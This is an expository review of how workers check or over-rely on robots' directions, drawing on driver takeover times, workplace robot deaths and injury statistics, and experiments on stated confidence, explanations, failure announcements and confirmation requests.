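Researchers have seldom timed people checking a robot's directions, but they have timed drivers in great detail. A conditionally automated car drives itself until it reaches a situation it cannot handle, then signals the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) defines takeover time as the time from this signal to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10%.

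In an earlier analysis of 520 cases, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual cases ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Four manufacturers reported averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds for takeovers in real cars. Drivers who face no immediate danger may take much longer. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for such takeovers.

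These distributions have a long tail of slow responses, so an average is a poor guide to how much time people need. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape for data with a long tail, half would have taken over within 3.2 seconds and 98% within 8.5 seconds. A limit set at the average would have been too short for about 41% of the drivers.

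If a picker's checks in the worked example took as long as these takeovers, the robot would have to allow about 5.2 more seconds per direction to raise q from 0.5 to 0.98. Over 400 directions, that adds up to about 35 minutes a shift. An employer would be unlikely to accept that delay for every bin light, but might accept it for the few directions that could injure somebody.

Liang and colleagues calculate that recommended time limits for takeovers exceed the takeover times by six seconds on average. The extra time is needed because a driver who has just touched the brake still has to deal with the danger. They also warn against asking too early, since a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat the request as a false alarm. In a warehouse, early directions can also go out of date. If a lamp turns green ten seconds before a worker reaches the aisle, the worker has plenty of time to check, but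 a forklift can enter after the worker has looked.

### Why takeover times may not carry over to work with robots

The main difference from automated driving is that the driver receives a request to take over. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that alerts shorten takeover time by 64.7%. A wrong direction from a robot comes with no such alert, so the worker has to both suspect a problem and check the direction.

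According to *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, drivers take over sooner when the situation is urgent, when they have done it before in the same experiment, and when the request is a sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal. They take longer when they are holding a device or looking at something else. A picker may also need longer to check a direction, because pickers usually have something in hand and are looking at a shelf.

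Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that most participants knew they were in an experiment, which probably made them more alert than usual. They add that the meta-analysis used averages, which can hide much longer individual times, and did not measure how well people drove after taking over.

Wang and Zhou's recordings from ordinary roads show that a driver can still have much to do when the automation switches off. In 2,031 of the 6,206 takeovers they examined, all during lane keeping or car following, the car was still closing in on the one ahead at the switch-off. The danger usually increased at first. In 78.5% of these 2,031 cases, the shortest time to a collision, calculated from the current closing speed, was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, this shortest time occurred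 about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off on average.

In the same recordings, drivers acted before the automation switched off in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, so in those cases they were not just reacting to the switch-off. But the recordings include only cases in which the automation switched off, so they leave out any driver who missed a danger and left the system running. The recordings therefore show how quickly drivers respond, but not how often they fail to.

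Workers have some advantages over drivers. A person on foot can stop within a step, while a car needs many metres, and someone who enters the same aisle hundreds of times a week knows where to look. Even so, when a direction raises no alarm, drivers' takeover times are more useful as a lower limit on the time a worker needs than as an estimate of it. Unlike a driver responding to a takeover request, the worker also has to work out that a normal-looking signal is wrong.

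### Spoken directions

Explaining a direction aloud takes time. *Timing the Message* (Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues, 2025) allows about 0.3 seconds for each spoken word. One of its examples, a driving assistant's "Ease off the gas, there's a car entering from your right", has eleven words and takes about 3.3 seconds. "Slow down!" takes 0.6 seconds, but a driver who doesn't know the reason may brake too hard and cause a rear-end collision.

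The order of the words matters as much as their number, because people can start to act before a sentence ends. Suppose a warehouse robot announces, "There is a forklift reversing behind the pallets on your left, so stop." The worker needs to hear "stop" immediately, but it comes after nearly four seconds, when someone walking at 1.4 metres a second has covered more than five metres. If the message begins with "Stop", the worker can react after 0.3 seconds and hear the reason while standing still.

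Hsu and colleagues trained software to decide when to speak and how long each message should be. They tested it in a simulated spacecraft landing and on a simulated motorway where other cars were merging. Software that treated messages as instantaneous succeeded in 22% of landings and 28% of drives. Software that allowed for the time it takes to speak succeeded in 94% and 87%, and allowing for the listener's reaction time as well raised the rates to 97% and 93%. In a harder version of the landing, the best software gave short alerts while the craft was in danger and saved longer messages for when it was stable.

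Software trained for reaction delays of about 0.6 seconds succeeded in 96% of landings when the simulated pilot reacted that quickly, but in none when the pilot took 0.9 seconds. Software trained for the longer delay succeeded in only 11%, so better timing could do little to make up for a delay that long.

These tests used simulated listeners rather than people, and a language model estimated the word at which a person would understand each message. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about real workers, though it is hard to dispute that ignoring speaking time has drawbacks.

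The simulated listeners also did what they were told as soon as they understood it. Software that learns from such listeners will tend to leave people enough time to obey a message but not to check it. In the invented aisle example, a check would add 1.5 seconds of looking and judging. A message that arrives just in time to be obeyed leaves no time for this, so q is close to zero and the worker either follows the robot blindly or acts too late.

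That may be acceptable for "stop", because a person on foot can usually stop safely even if the robot is wrong, but not for "go" or "reach in now". A robot has to give those directions early enough for the worker to understand what to look for, and then look, before acting.

### When only the robot can see

More time helps only if the worker has something to check the direction against. In Hsu and colleagues' landing simulation, the danger zones were visible only to the software, so a pilot who doubted a message could not have learned whether it was true, however long they waited. In the model, d is zero in this case, so the chance of catching a wrong direction is also zero, no matter how often or how quickly the person checks.

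Many checks that seem impossible can be done with more time, so the difficulty is one of q. The worker at the aisle cannot see the forklift from the path but can see it by leaning forward. Walking round a stack of pallets to look takes longer.

Some checks would fail however much time was available. A worker cannot tell by looking why an arm has stopped, feel whether a gripper's force sensor has drifted, or see a person whom the robot's camera has picked up on the far side of a wall. Sometimes the evidence comes too late, as it did for the people who followed a circling robot in Robinette and colleagues' pilot tests.

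Even a few directions of this kind can undo much of the benefit of better checking. The worker described earlier acts on a wrong direction about every 24 shifts. If 40% of the robot's wrong directions concerned things only the robot can sense, the average d would fall from 0.9 to 0.54, and the worker would act on a wrong direction about every 9.5 shifts, despite checking as often and as quickly as before.

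A screen doesn't solve this if it shows the robot's own data. If the scanner misses the forklift, the map on the screen will also show an empty aisle, so comparing it with the lamp won't reveal the error. The worker needs a source of information that is independent of the robot, such as a mirror at the corner, a separate sensor or a colleague who can see into the aisle. If the robot's sensors are the only basis for judging when an arm is safe to approach, the worker needs a safeguard that works even when nobody spots the error.

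## Injuries and deaths in work with robots

Some wrong directions can injure or kill, and the worker's chance of preventing that depends on what they can see before they act.

### How an unchecked direction can hurt someone

A worker about to enter an aisle that isn't clear can avoid a forklift only by looking in the second or two before stepping in. At a robot cell, the fenced area around an industrial robot, workers can see where the arm is before they enter, but once inside they often have to turn their back to it to do the job.

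A pause is harder to check, because watching a still arm for longer doesn't show why it has stopped. The worker has to check something else before reaching in, such as whether the power switch is off and locked, because once the arm moves it is usually too late to get out of the way.

A worker can often tell from the label or shape that a robot has presented the wrong part, but they may not notice that it weighs 25 kilograms instead of 5 until they have begun to lift it. A wrong part can also hurt someone much later. A worker can read the grade on a bolt while holding it, but if they install one that is too weak, it may not break for weeks, and it may then injure somebody else standing beside the machine.

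A worker who follows a robot along a dangerous route can often see other ways out at the start, but may not see a locked door or a fire until near the end, when there is no time to turn back.

The best-documented accidents all happened to people who were within a robot's reach. None of them involved a wrong part or a wrong route.

### The 1979 death at Ford

Robert Williams, 25, was one of three men who operated a five-storey automated parts store at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. A division of Litton Industries had built the store. One-ton carts ran through it on rubber wheels and used mechanical arms to shelve and retrieve castings.

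According to trial testimony reported in the Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), the machine had been giving workers apparently wrong counts of the parts on its shelves. Lawyers for Williams's family said it was also too slow. Someone therefore asked Williams to climb into the racks and fetch parts by hand. He went in at the third level while the carts were still running, and one struck him from behind and crushed him.

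Another newspaper report of the trial, which Levine copied to an online discussion group, adds that the machine ran silently. It kept working for about 30 minutes after Williams died, until colleagues noticed he was missing and found his body.

In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), the Michigan Court of Appeals dated Williams's death to 26 January and wrote that he had gone in to investigate a malfunction. The newspapers reported instead that he died on 25 January and had gone in to fetch parts.

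In 1983, a jury found Litton liable and awarded the family $10 million. A Litton spokesman said the equipment was not at fault, and the company later settled for less without admitting negligence. It then tried to recover the money from Ford, alleging that Ford had not sent Williams for training and had let him enter while the lockout system was off, though it should have been on whenever anyone was inside. The Michigan Supreme Court ended that attempt on legal grounds in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), so the courts never decided whether the allegations were true.

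The testimony about the parts counts is good evidence that a machine gave workers wrong information before a death. The workers had noticed that the counts seemed wrong, so this was not over-reliance. Williams died because someone had to go into the racks and do by hand what the machine was failing to do. Checking a robot's information can therefore be more dangerous than accepting it. If everyone had accepted the counts, Ford might have lost some production, but Williams would have had less reason to be in the racks.

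Williams may instead have relied on silence, concluding that no cart was moving near him because he heard none, but nobody knows what he believed. His family's lawyers argued that the machine should have had devices to warn workers that it was running. Before he climbed onto the rack, he could perhaps have seen other carts moving or found out whether the lockout was on. Once he was up there, he had little chance of seeing a silent cart behind him.

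### Two deaths in Goseong

Two more recent deaths happened in the same South Korean county, Goseong. On the evening of 7 November 2023, a man in his forties was checking a robot's sensor at a plant that packs bell peppers. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots, CBS News reported. Problems with the sensor had already delayed a test run by two days, according to The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death after confusing him with box*. The robot's gripper pushed him against a conveyor belt and crushed his face and chest, and he died of his injuries.

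A robot that crushed a worker to death may have closed its gripper on whatever set off the sensor, since a police investigator said that it simply picked up boxes and put them on pallets. News reports, including Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, said the robot had mistaken him for a box, which may make it sound more intelligent than it was.

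Either way, the error was in how the robot detected objects. The reports mention no lamp, message or movement indicating to the man that he could safely approach. He may have thought that a waiting arm had stopped for good, but he had more reason than most people to doubt this robot, since he was there to check its sensor. Before he came within reach, he needed above all to know whether the arm could move. Sensor tests often require the power to be on, which makes this kind of work especially dangerous.

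The second death followed an accident on 21 September 2026 at a factory of Ottogi SF, an affiliate of the food company Ottogi. According to the Korean news report *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026), a robot that stacks goods on pallets developed a fault during a test. Staff stopped it, dealt with the problem and told the workers to leave the area. A contractor's employee in his forties was still inside, tidying products on a pallet, and nobody noticed him before the robot restarted. It crushed his upper body, and he died four days later. In late September, police and the labour ministry were still investigating.

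In this case, the people who restarted the machine wrongly treated the space as clear. They could have discovered the mistake by looking behind the pallets or counting people out before restarting it. It is unclear whether the man had heard the instruction to leave, or whether he thought the machine would stay off. Nothing in the report suggests that the robot signalled that the area was empty.

### Deaths in which workers may have misread a robot

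A false cue could plausibly explain several American accidents, but the official descriptions are too short to confirm it. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in an online register of accidents, describes one of the clearest examples, a death on 29 March 2018. A 63-year-old worker entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment so he could check the repair. He watched the cell's three robots complete two cycles without a problem. During the third, he entered one robot's area, and the robot came down on his head.

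After two normal cycles, he may have thought that the robots were safe to approach, or that he knew when this one would be out of the way. If so, he was relying on very little evidence. But he may also have seen something wrong and gone in to fix it. He could see that the robots were running, but he probably didn't know when the arm would come down.

Other accidents also fit the pattern of people mistaking a pause for a stop. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, describes a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again and crushed him. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, describe a less serious accident in which someone reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch and a wheel ran over their hand. In both cases, the person could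 see that the vehicle was still but probably couldn't tell that it was about to move.

In 1984, the operator of a die-casting system crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, and the back end of the robot pinned him against a pole. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, writes that the operator had apparently thought the back end was safe, although he had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. He could have watched the back end swing before he crossed the rail, but people watching a robot work naturally look at the end that holds the part.

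Layne describes four deaths from official investigations, including the 1984 case and the forklift case. He notes that in all four, nobody had properly shut off the robot's power or locked it out. This is better established than any guess about what the victims believed. If the power had been off and locked out, a mistaken belief that the machine had stopped would probably not have killed them.

### How many people robots injure and kill

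Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched a national census of deaths at work and found 41 that involved robots between 1992 and 2017. Sanders and colleagues (2024) studied nonfatal injuries in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, using severe-injury reports held by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. Suresh and colleagues instead used compensation claims from Ohio, where the state system insures about two thirds of workers.

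| Source | What it counts | Total | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | 34 | 7 |
| Sanders and colleagues | US accidents with severe injuries, 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 | 23 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 937 | 64 |

In 75 of the Ohio claims, the researchers could not tell whether the robot was fixed or mobile. In the OSHA reports, fixed robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. Most of the Ohio injuries were minor, and 85% of claims involved no more than a week away from work.

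In 32 of the 41 deaths (78%), the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. The descriptions mention maintenance of the robot in 24 deaths (59%). Seventeen of these descriptions specify the type of work, and in 12 of those the victim was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The descriptions mention maintenance in 73% of the deaths from 2005 onwards, compared with 42% of the earlier ones, but Layne warns that more detailed descriptions may explain the increase.

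The share of deaths that involved entering a cell is less certain. About a quarter of Layne's descriptions mention a cell, cage or curtain, but the victim had not necessarily gone into one. In a report on the 1984 death, the CDC, the US public health agency, cited older surveys in which unauthorised entry accounted for 11.2% of robot injuries in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden. In both countries, the largest share of injuries happened during programming or repair.

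The typical victim in these records is therefore quite different from a picker following a light. People who clear jams or repair sensors usually approach a robot because it has already malfunctioned, so they have good reason to distrust its directions, but they trust that it won't move.

About one in ten of the Ohio claims came from temporary-agency workers, most of them in factories. Suresh and colleagues point out that such workers often lack training and don't know the workplace well. In this they resemble the participants in the evacuation experiments more than a picker with ten years' experience does. But we don't know how many agency workers worked near robots, so we can't tell whether they were at greater risk.

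Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of the claims as involving collaboration with a robot. Many of these probably involved ordinary industrial robots that people loaded or worked beside, rather than modern cobots, because the claims go back to 2001, well before the safety standards for collaborative arms, which the researchers date to 2012 and 2016.

Ohio claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. US deaths stayed between seven and nine in each period of about five years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000, so the risk per robot has probably fallen. Neither study measured how many hours people spent near robots, so the risk per hour can't be calculated from their data.

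### What accident records leave out

The number of deaths depends on what people count as a robot. NIOSH had earlier reported 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, while Layne found 41 over a period two years longer. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each match. He believes this search missed some deaths.

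Layne's search would not have found a more recent accident, because the summary doesn't contain the word "robot". According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Crushed By Palletizer Machine*, a worker at a cheese manufacturer died in February 2024 after a sweeper arm pinned him against a column. His employer thought he "may have entered" the machine to straighten a crooked box, but the reason he was there is uncertain.

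Accounts of the same death can also conflict. Claims Journal's *NIOSH* (2019) describes a worker who died in 2001 after putting his head beneath a robot to inspect a moulding machine. Layne describes what appears to be the same case, but says the worker was on top of the robot, looking for tools. Neither account explains why he thought he had time.

The Ohio claims describe each injury in only one to three sentences. In 55% of claims, Suresh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they couldn't tell whether it had power. Descriptions this short will rarely mention details such as whether a lamp was green. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* also reports that injury databases lack detail on how robot accidents happened.

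An investigator trying to identify over-reliance would have to establish what the robot signalled, whether the signal was wrong, whether the worker acted on it, and whether there was time to check it. The robot's logs might show what it signalled, if the employer kept them. A worker who survives can explain what they thought the signal meant, but after a fatal accident investigators may have only the position of the body and the memories of colleagues. None of the accounts above establishes all four facts. This could be because workers rarely follow wrong signals into danger, or because investigators rarely ask whether they did.

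Better investigations would still leave out the wrong directions that hurt nobody. In one hypothetical warehouse, robots give 1,000 wrong directions a year and workers catch 900. In another, robots give 100 and workers catch none. Workers act on 100 wrong directions in each warehouse, so if the dangers are similar, the accident records will show about the same number of injuries, although over-reliance is far worse in the second warehouse.

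## Warnings, stated confidence, explanations and requests for confirmation

Designers have tried to help workers catch a robot's wrong instructions by having it state how sure it is, give its reasons, admit a fault or ask for confirmation. Researchers often judge these measures by asking people how much they trust the robot afterwards. But trust ratings don't measure whether workers reject wrong instructions and still follow correct ones, which they must do for the robot to be both safe and useful.

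*Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance and under-reliance separately, using cases in which a person's first answer differed from an AI's. Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that people switched to, and under-reliance is the share of correct AI answers that they didn't switch to. A robot that began every direction with "I may be wrong" might halve over-reliance just by making people ignore half of its directions, whether or not they were correct.

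### Stated confidence

A bin light that is only on or off doesn't show how confident the robot is in its direction. Suppose the robot also shows a confidence percentage with each light. In 1,000 picks, it shows 99% for 900 directions, of which 9 are wrong, and 70% for the other 100, of which 30 are wrong. These percentages are calibrated because they match how often the directions are right. A picker who checks only the 100 directions marked 70%, at three seconds each, takes five minutes and covers 30 of the 39 errors. Checking 100 directions at random would take as long and cover about four.

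If the robot is overconfident and shows 95% for the doubtful picks, a picker who checks anything below 90% will check nothing and miss all 39 errors. But the signal still separates doubtful picks from safe ones, so a picker who has learned that picks marked 95% are right only 70% of the time can use it as well as a calibrated one. A robot that showed 96.1% for every pick would be calibrated but useless for deciding which picks to check.

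People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated signal if they quickly find out whether they were right. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only how confident an AI was, judged whether its answer was correct, and got immediate feedback. They improved with practice when the AI was overconfident or underconfident, and even when it was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. A picker may not get feedback until an hour later, at the packing station, and a worker can't safely learn by trial and error when to doubt a green lamp.

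In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill measured what people did when a robot wrongly declared a place safe. They analysed data from 140 people who played an online game with a simulated scout robot. In each of three missions, the robot scanned eight buildings and declared each one safe or dangerous. The player then entered with or without protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on. Anyone who met danger without the gear died in the game and had to restart the mission.

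Some players had a robot that was always right, while others had one whose faulty camera sometimes missed gunmen, leading it to report that the building was safe. The robot gave its assessment alone, with its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or with a list of what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected.

The researchers report how often players followed the faulty robot and how often they decided correctly. They say about one in six of the robot's directions was wrong. If that rate held in every group, readers can use the follow and correct-decision rates to estimate roughly how often players followed right directions and how often they followed wrong ones.

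| What the faulty robot added | Correct decisions | Right directions followed (estimate) | Wrong directions followed (estimate) | Trust in its ability (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.9% | 78% | 57% | 4.31 |
| Its confidence | 91.9% | 96% | 28% | 6.15 |
| What its sensors detected | 87.0% | 91% | 34% | 6.07 |

Both additions seem to have roughly halved over-reliance and led players to follow more of the right directions. Players also trusted the faulty robot more, so someone who looked only at the trust ratings might have concluded that the additions were dangerous. The estimates are uncertain because the groups had only 18 to 31 players and because restarting a mission may have changed the mix of right and wrong directions. Neither addition made a significant difference with the robot that was always right.

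The stated confidence helped because the robot had several sensors. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might still pick up a hostile conversation, and the conflict lowered the robot's confidence in just the cases where it was wrong. A warehouse robot whose only scanner can't see behind the pallets has no second sensor to contradict it, so it may show 99% confidence that the path is clear while a forklift is backing out from behind them.

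Experiments with AI on screens give mixed results on stated confidence. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence led people to follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that in a question-answering task, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites a survey in which overstating an AI's confidence improved the decisions people made with it. That could happen if people had been relying on the AI too little, but overstating confidence would be dangerous for a robot that workers already rely on too much.

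Words like "probably" may be worse than numbers for stating confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording made people accept fewer of an AI's answers without improving their own accuracy.

Workers also need to know what a percentage refers to. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a robot can be unsure which object a phrase means, whether an action will work, or whether something in the scene has really moved, and that a single score can hide these differences. A lamp labelled "97%" might mean that the robot's own route is clear, which doesn't show that the different route a worker is about to walk is safe.

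### Explanations and transparency

An explanation can help a worker find an error in a robot's instruction, or it can just make the instruction more convincing. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, one experiment found that explanations led people to accept more correct recommendations but not to reject more incorrect ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments with 301 people in which longer explanations made them more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

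The most useful clue about when explanations work comes from five studies with 731 people in total, summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026). Explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking the answer less effort than doing the task alone. A picker can easily check "Order line 3, M8 bolts" against the label on the bin, but has no easy way to check "I chose this bin using your order and the current stock map".

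*AI, Take the Wheel* similarly reports that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. It also cites research in which explanations helped most when they showed where and why the AI might fail. In the aisle, the robot might say "I can't see behind the pallets on the left", so that the worker knows where to look.

In a healthcare-robot experiment by Wang and colleagues, most people followed the robot whether or not it explained its records in detail. The explanation also made no significant difference to how reliable and competent they thought the robot was.

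The detailed explanation made people less likely to blame the user and raised the share who suspected that someone else had altered the robot's information from about 5% to 35%. The researchers call the general tendency to follow the robot overtrust, but the video never showed which time was correct, so the experiment shows that people kept relying on the robot, not that they kept making mistakes.

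Showing people what a robot can see may also backfire. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) compared several ways of drawing a robot's field of view over the real scene. Among people who misjudged what the robot could see, confidence averaged 6.5 out of 7 with a design called Extended Blocks and between 5.25 and 5.57 with three other designs. A worker who is wrongly certain that a robot's scanner covers the whole aisle has little reason to check the aisle themselves.

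Similarly, players who saw only the scout robot's confidence felt that they understood how it made decisions, although a percentage does not show how. They could tell when to put on protective gear but could not work out that the camera was broken. Players who saw what each sensor had detected could in principle have worked that out, which matters in a workplace where somebody has to repair the robot.

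### Robots that announce their own failures

A robot that detects its own mistake can point it out. Tabatabaei and colleagues tested this with 54 people, who each worked with a robot to solve six tangram puzzles by placing flat shapes on a printed outline. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or didn't close its gripper properly and carried on as if it had picked up the piece. Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw each of the three failures once.

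Each participant experienced three reactions from the robot, one after each failure, in varying order. The robot either stayed silent, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it if necessary, or named the fault and apologised. When it named a misplaced or missed piece, it also corrected the problem.

Average trust fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first one. When the robot misplaced or missed a piece, people trusted it more after a vague or exact announcement than after silence, and the two kinds of announcement worked about equally well. When the robot froze, announcements made no significant difference. Seeing the same failure repeatedly did not preserve trust significantly better than seeing different ones, but people rated the robot as less intelligent when its second failure differed from its first.

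Tabatabaei and colleagues measured trust and perceived intelligence, but not whether people caught more mistakes. Their interviews give some reason to think announcements could help people catch them. One participant said a misplaced piece "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". Being told that the robot was at fault might stop people from abandoning a correct judgement in this way.

The announcements came too late to prevent injuries because the robot spoke only after its arm had returned to the starting position. Some participants had thought the robot froze because it was processing. That is a safe assumption beside a factory arm, since anyone who makes it will expect the arm to move again. But a worker who thinks the arm has finished needs a warning during the pause, before reaching in.

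A robot also can't report a failure it hasn't detected, such as its scanner missing the forklift. Workers beside a robot that usually reports its mistakes might even come to assume that all is well when it reports nothing. The students in Skitka's experiment often missed events that their aid failed to announce.

### Requests for confirmation

A robot can ask before it acts instead of reporting a mistake afterwards. In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026) compared a robot that acted on requests straight away with one that always confirmed its understanding first. Each of the 32 participants worked with the robot on two simulated tasks: stocking shelves in a grocery shop, and preparing an injection for a critically ill patient while a ten-minute timer ran.

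The researchers also varied whether the robot understood requests correctly or misread them in plausible ways, which made four groups of eight people. A second robot also made indirect requests, so that every participant saw how the first robot handled them.

Participants rated their own effort higher when the robot asked for confirmation. The published standard error is 0.002, implausibly small for 32 people, so the statistical model may not have fitted properly. The interviews are more informative. People stocking shelves found it tiring to be asked to confirm obvious requests, and one "just wanted to press a skip button". In the medical task, participants tended to welcome the extra questions as a safeguard, and some whose robot hadn't asked for confirmation said it should have.

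Confirmation also affected who had to notice a misunderstanding. When the robot misread a request and acted without asking, people had to work out from its movements what it had understood, and then correct it. One participant started asking the robot questions, such as whether it knew where the 30 grams of powder was, before letting it fetch anything.

Zhang and colleagues recommend confirmation when mistakes would be serious, even if the robot is confident. For minor tasks, they think a robot can usually act without confirmation if the person can interrupt it. This advice is sensible, but they didn't count how many errors confirmation prevented. Participants also knew the patient was imaginary, and six said the higher stakes therefore made no difference to how they felt.

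The robot in this experiment was checking an instruction that a person had given. When the robot gives the direction, the worker may know less about the answer. A person who asked for the white box can easily answer "Do you want the white box?", but a worker asked "Is the aisle clear?" has to go and look. If a robot asked such a question with each of its 400 directions in a shift, and each answer took three seconds, the worker would spend 20 minutes answering and would probably soon start saying yes without looking.

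### Voice, lights and displays

A robot can give the same message through a loudspeaker, a lamp or a screen. In *Feedback modalities in human-cobot collaboration*, Biton, Cohen and Shoval (2026) compared the three in a study of 79 engineering students who worked with a cobot on two tasks. In one, the student and cobot took turns adding blocks to a tower. In the other, they pulled strings to steer a ball along a path, with the student controlling one direction and the cobot the other.

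| Cue | Average time, block tower | Average time, ball task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 min | 2.05 min |
| Voice | 2.62 min | 1.85 min |
| Screen | 2.87 min | 1.70 min |
| Voice and screen | 3.05 min | 1.57 min |
| Marker showing the next target | not tested | 1.23 min |

Cues slowed the students down in the tower task, where they could already see whose turn it was, but sped them up in the ball task, where they had to coordinate continuously. Even in the tower task, 77% said they understood the task well with voice and screen cues together, compared with 66% without cues. Everyone tried the cues in the same order, so practice may explain part of the improvement in the ball task.

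In *Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, St. George and colleagues, 2025), 84 people in teams of three or four practised resuscitation on a manikin with a robotic crash cart, a trolley that holds emergency supplies. A hidden operator made the cart indicate which drawer to open and when to give medication. Teams reported the lowest workload when the cart named the drawer aloud and flashed its lights as a medication reminder. They reported a higher workload when it used lights for the drawer and speech for the reminder, and the highest when it gave no cues.

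The choice of cue depends on who needs the message and where they are. Tanjim and colleagues note that people away from the cart may miss its lights, and that speech reaches them but adds to the noise of an emergency room. In pilot sessions, participants couldn't interpret plain alert sounds. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which users misread a robot's status lights as confirmation that it had detected their gestures, when the lights only showed whether it was moving.

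Neither the cobot nor the crash cart gave wrong cues as part of the test, so these experiments don't show which cue format helps people reject wrong ones. A cue that is quick and pleasant to follow may be just as persuasive when it is wrong. If the cart says only "Drawer 1", the listener has nothing to check. Adding the drug's name, as in "Adrenaline, drawer 1", would at least let someone notice that the drawer holds something else. Researchers could easily test this by having the cart occasionally name the wrong drawer in a simulation.

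### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. Researchers call methods that do this cognitive forcing functions. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose, and Buçinca and colleagues tested similar prompts for AI advice in 2021. A common version withholds the AI's recommendation until the person has given their own answer.

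*AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, such prompts have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the versions that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. An employer would have trouble keeping such a prompt in use if workers found ways around it.

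*AI Watchdog* cites a later, less encouraging experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing prompts did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the prompts most.

Committing to an answer also doesn't make people keep it. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone mission, participants gave their own answer first and still switched in 58% of disagreements with a robot whose advice was random. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from an AI's. People adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. Asking workers to decide before the robot advises them may therefore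 protect a picker who is sure of the order slip but do little for a new worker who isn't.

These prompts work poorly when time is short, because they add a step to a check that may already take too long. In the model from the section on checking time, suppose a prompt raises the share of directions that a worker tries to check from 50% to 90%, but the extra step cuts the share of checks that finish in time from 98% to 50%. If a finished check still reveals 90% of errors, the worker will catch 40.5% of wrong directions instead of 44%, so the work becomes slightly more dangerous even though the worker tries to check more often.

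Asking workers for their own judgement before the robot gives its answer suits slower choices that they can make from independent evidence, such as reading the required bolt grade from a drawing before the robot presents a part. A robot should never delay an urgent instruction such as "stop" to ask for the worker's judgement. Asking first also doesn't help when nobody can tell by looking why an arm has paused, because the worker can only guess.

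### Estimating a worker's trust and adapting to it

All of these measures interrupt workers who already check properly as well as those who don't. A robot could in principle interrupt less if it could estimate how much a worker trusted it from behaviour such as reaction time and head movement. It could then change how it moves or what it says, for example by warning a worker who seemed too trusting or giving one who seemed too wary a reason to rely on it.

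In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm poured coarse salt into a beaker held by each of 14 participants, who believed the salt was a hazardous chemical. Each participant did this 16 times while the arm varied its speed, its distance from them and the height from which it poured. From the second pour onwards, they said whether the new motion or their favourite so far inspired more trust.

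The team then used software to predict these choices from body tracking and the robot's movements. The best model was right 84.07% of the time. Its predictions depended most on reaction time and on attention to the task, which the team inferred from head direction.

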